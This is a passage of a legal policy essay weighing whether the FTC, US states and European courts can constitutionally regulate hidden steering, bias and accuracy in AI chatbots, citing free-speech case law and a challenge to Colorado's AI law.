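The FTC's choice of examples also makes its draft more vulnerable, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that single out a viewpoint. Sayyed observes that the hidden aims the draft mentions, such as "equity", all belong to one side of American politics, and that it exempts some safety refusals without explaining why consumers would expect them. In both cases, an undisclosed aim keeps a user from getting the answer she asked for. Sayyed would apply one principle to every undisclosed aim, whatever its politics, which would help the FTC as well as the companies.

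Courts apply a separate constitutional test to required disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, but in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to abortion, a contested subject. The government could probably require a company to disclose that "This chatbot earns a commission on medicines from one manufacturer," but probably not that "This chatbot puts ideology before accuracy," because the company would then have to adopt the government's opinion of its product.

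The FTC's recent draft on personalised pricing avoids this difficulty. According to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026), the agency concedes that it cannot ban the practice outright and encourages retailers to disclose it. A shop can state that it used a customer's browsing history to set a price without taking a position on anything. The three groups suggest similar disclosures for AI, such as the sources of training data or the system prompt. They think mandatory benchmark scores should wait, because current benchmarks often don't measure what they are supposed to.

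The same limits apply to the states. In April 2026, xAI challenged a Colorado law on constitutional grounds. The Justice Department joined the case and argued that the law made developers discriminate, in violation of equal protection. On April 27, according to PPC Land, the court barred the attorney general from enforcing the law, or any amendment to it, until the state had finished making its rules and the court had ruled on the challenge. The legislature replaced the law soon afterwards, so the arguments against the old text may not apply to the new one. Cato believes the new law also violates developers' freedom of speech. If a court agreed, its reasoning would also threaten the FTC's statement, because Colorado and the FTC would both be telling developers what their models should aim for.

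### European law weighs falsehood differently

European courts instead apply Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression but lists reasons for restricting it, including health and the reputation of others. A restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society. Judges therefore focus less on whether a rule concerns the content of speech and more on whether it goes further than its purpose requires. A duty to test a health chatbot on drug interactions would have a good chance of being upheld, since the danger is serious and the burden falls on a company selling a service.

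Some countries also give false statements less protection. Germany's Constitutional Court holds that freedom of opinion does not protect factual claims that the speaker knows are untrue or that have already been proved untrue. A German court may also give a company's interest in expression less weight when an algorithm generated the words, as the Munich judgment on AI Overviews showed.

European law does not permit a general ban on doubtful claims either. During Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, Sergiy Salov handed out copies of a fake newspaper report that one of the candidates had died, and a court convicted him. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10. It reasoned that people may discuss and pass on information even if they strongly suspect it is not true, because otherwise they could not freely express views about statements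 in the mass media. A law that made chatbots decline every disputed question before an election would face a similar objection from their users.

### Who would decide what is accurate?

Constitutional limits matter here partly because the people who enforce a truth standard may have an interest in the answer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF give an example relevant to health chatbots. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded in December 2025 that the best evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now describes the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim" on its website. A chatbot that reports the evidence correctly therefore contradicts one federal agency, and another would judge its accuracy.

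Such an agency can influence what chatbots tell people without winning in court or even bringing a case. Investigations are expensive, and the FTC concedes in a footnote that it may be difficult to draw an exact line around what counts as bias. A company that is unsure where the line is will avoid answers that might cross it, most likely by giving ones that the current government won't dislike. The Supreme Court recognised this danger in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), when it ruled against a state commission that had sent booksellers lists of objectionable books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but its notices worked as threats. A later administration with different politics could use the same accuracy standard against different answers.

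The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations want the FTC to withdraw its draft. That would leave real harm in place, because hidden steering is hard for users to discover. If a provider steers one answer in 50 towards a sponsor, a patient who asks 20 questions a year will get a steered answer about once every two and a half years, and will have no way to recognise it. Sayyed is right that competition disciplines sellers of cheap products that people use often and can easily compare, but users can compare how clearly two chatbots write much more easily than they can detect a commission.

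The risk of political capture depends largely on what an enforcer has to prove. To act against the sponsored chatbot, the FTC would need evidence of the payment, the reward in training, the advertisement and the missing notice. A court could check each of these, and the FTC wouldn't need an official opinion on any question of medicine or politics. But the FTC couldn't act against a chatbot for giving a slanted account of American history without first deciding what an unslanted account would include.

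A rule confined to the first kind of proof would miss some deception. A developer with strong political views could slant thousands of answers about minimum wages, and the FTC could do nothing as long as the developer made no specific promise about them. Users would depend on rival chatbots, journalists and the developer's own disclosures to correct the slant. This is a serious problem because few people compare answers, but they already face it with newspapers and books. They would have fewer ways to correct the error if a regulator could impose the same slant on every chatbot.
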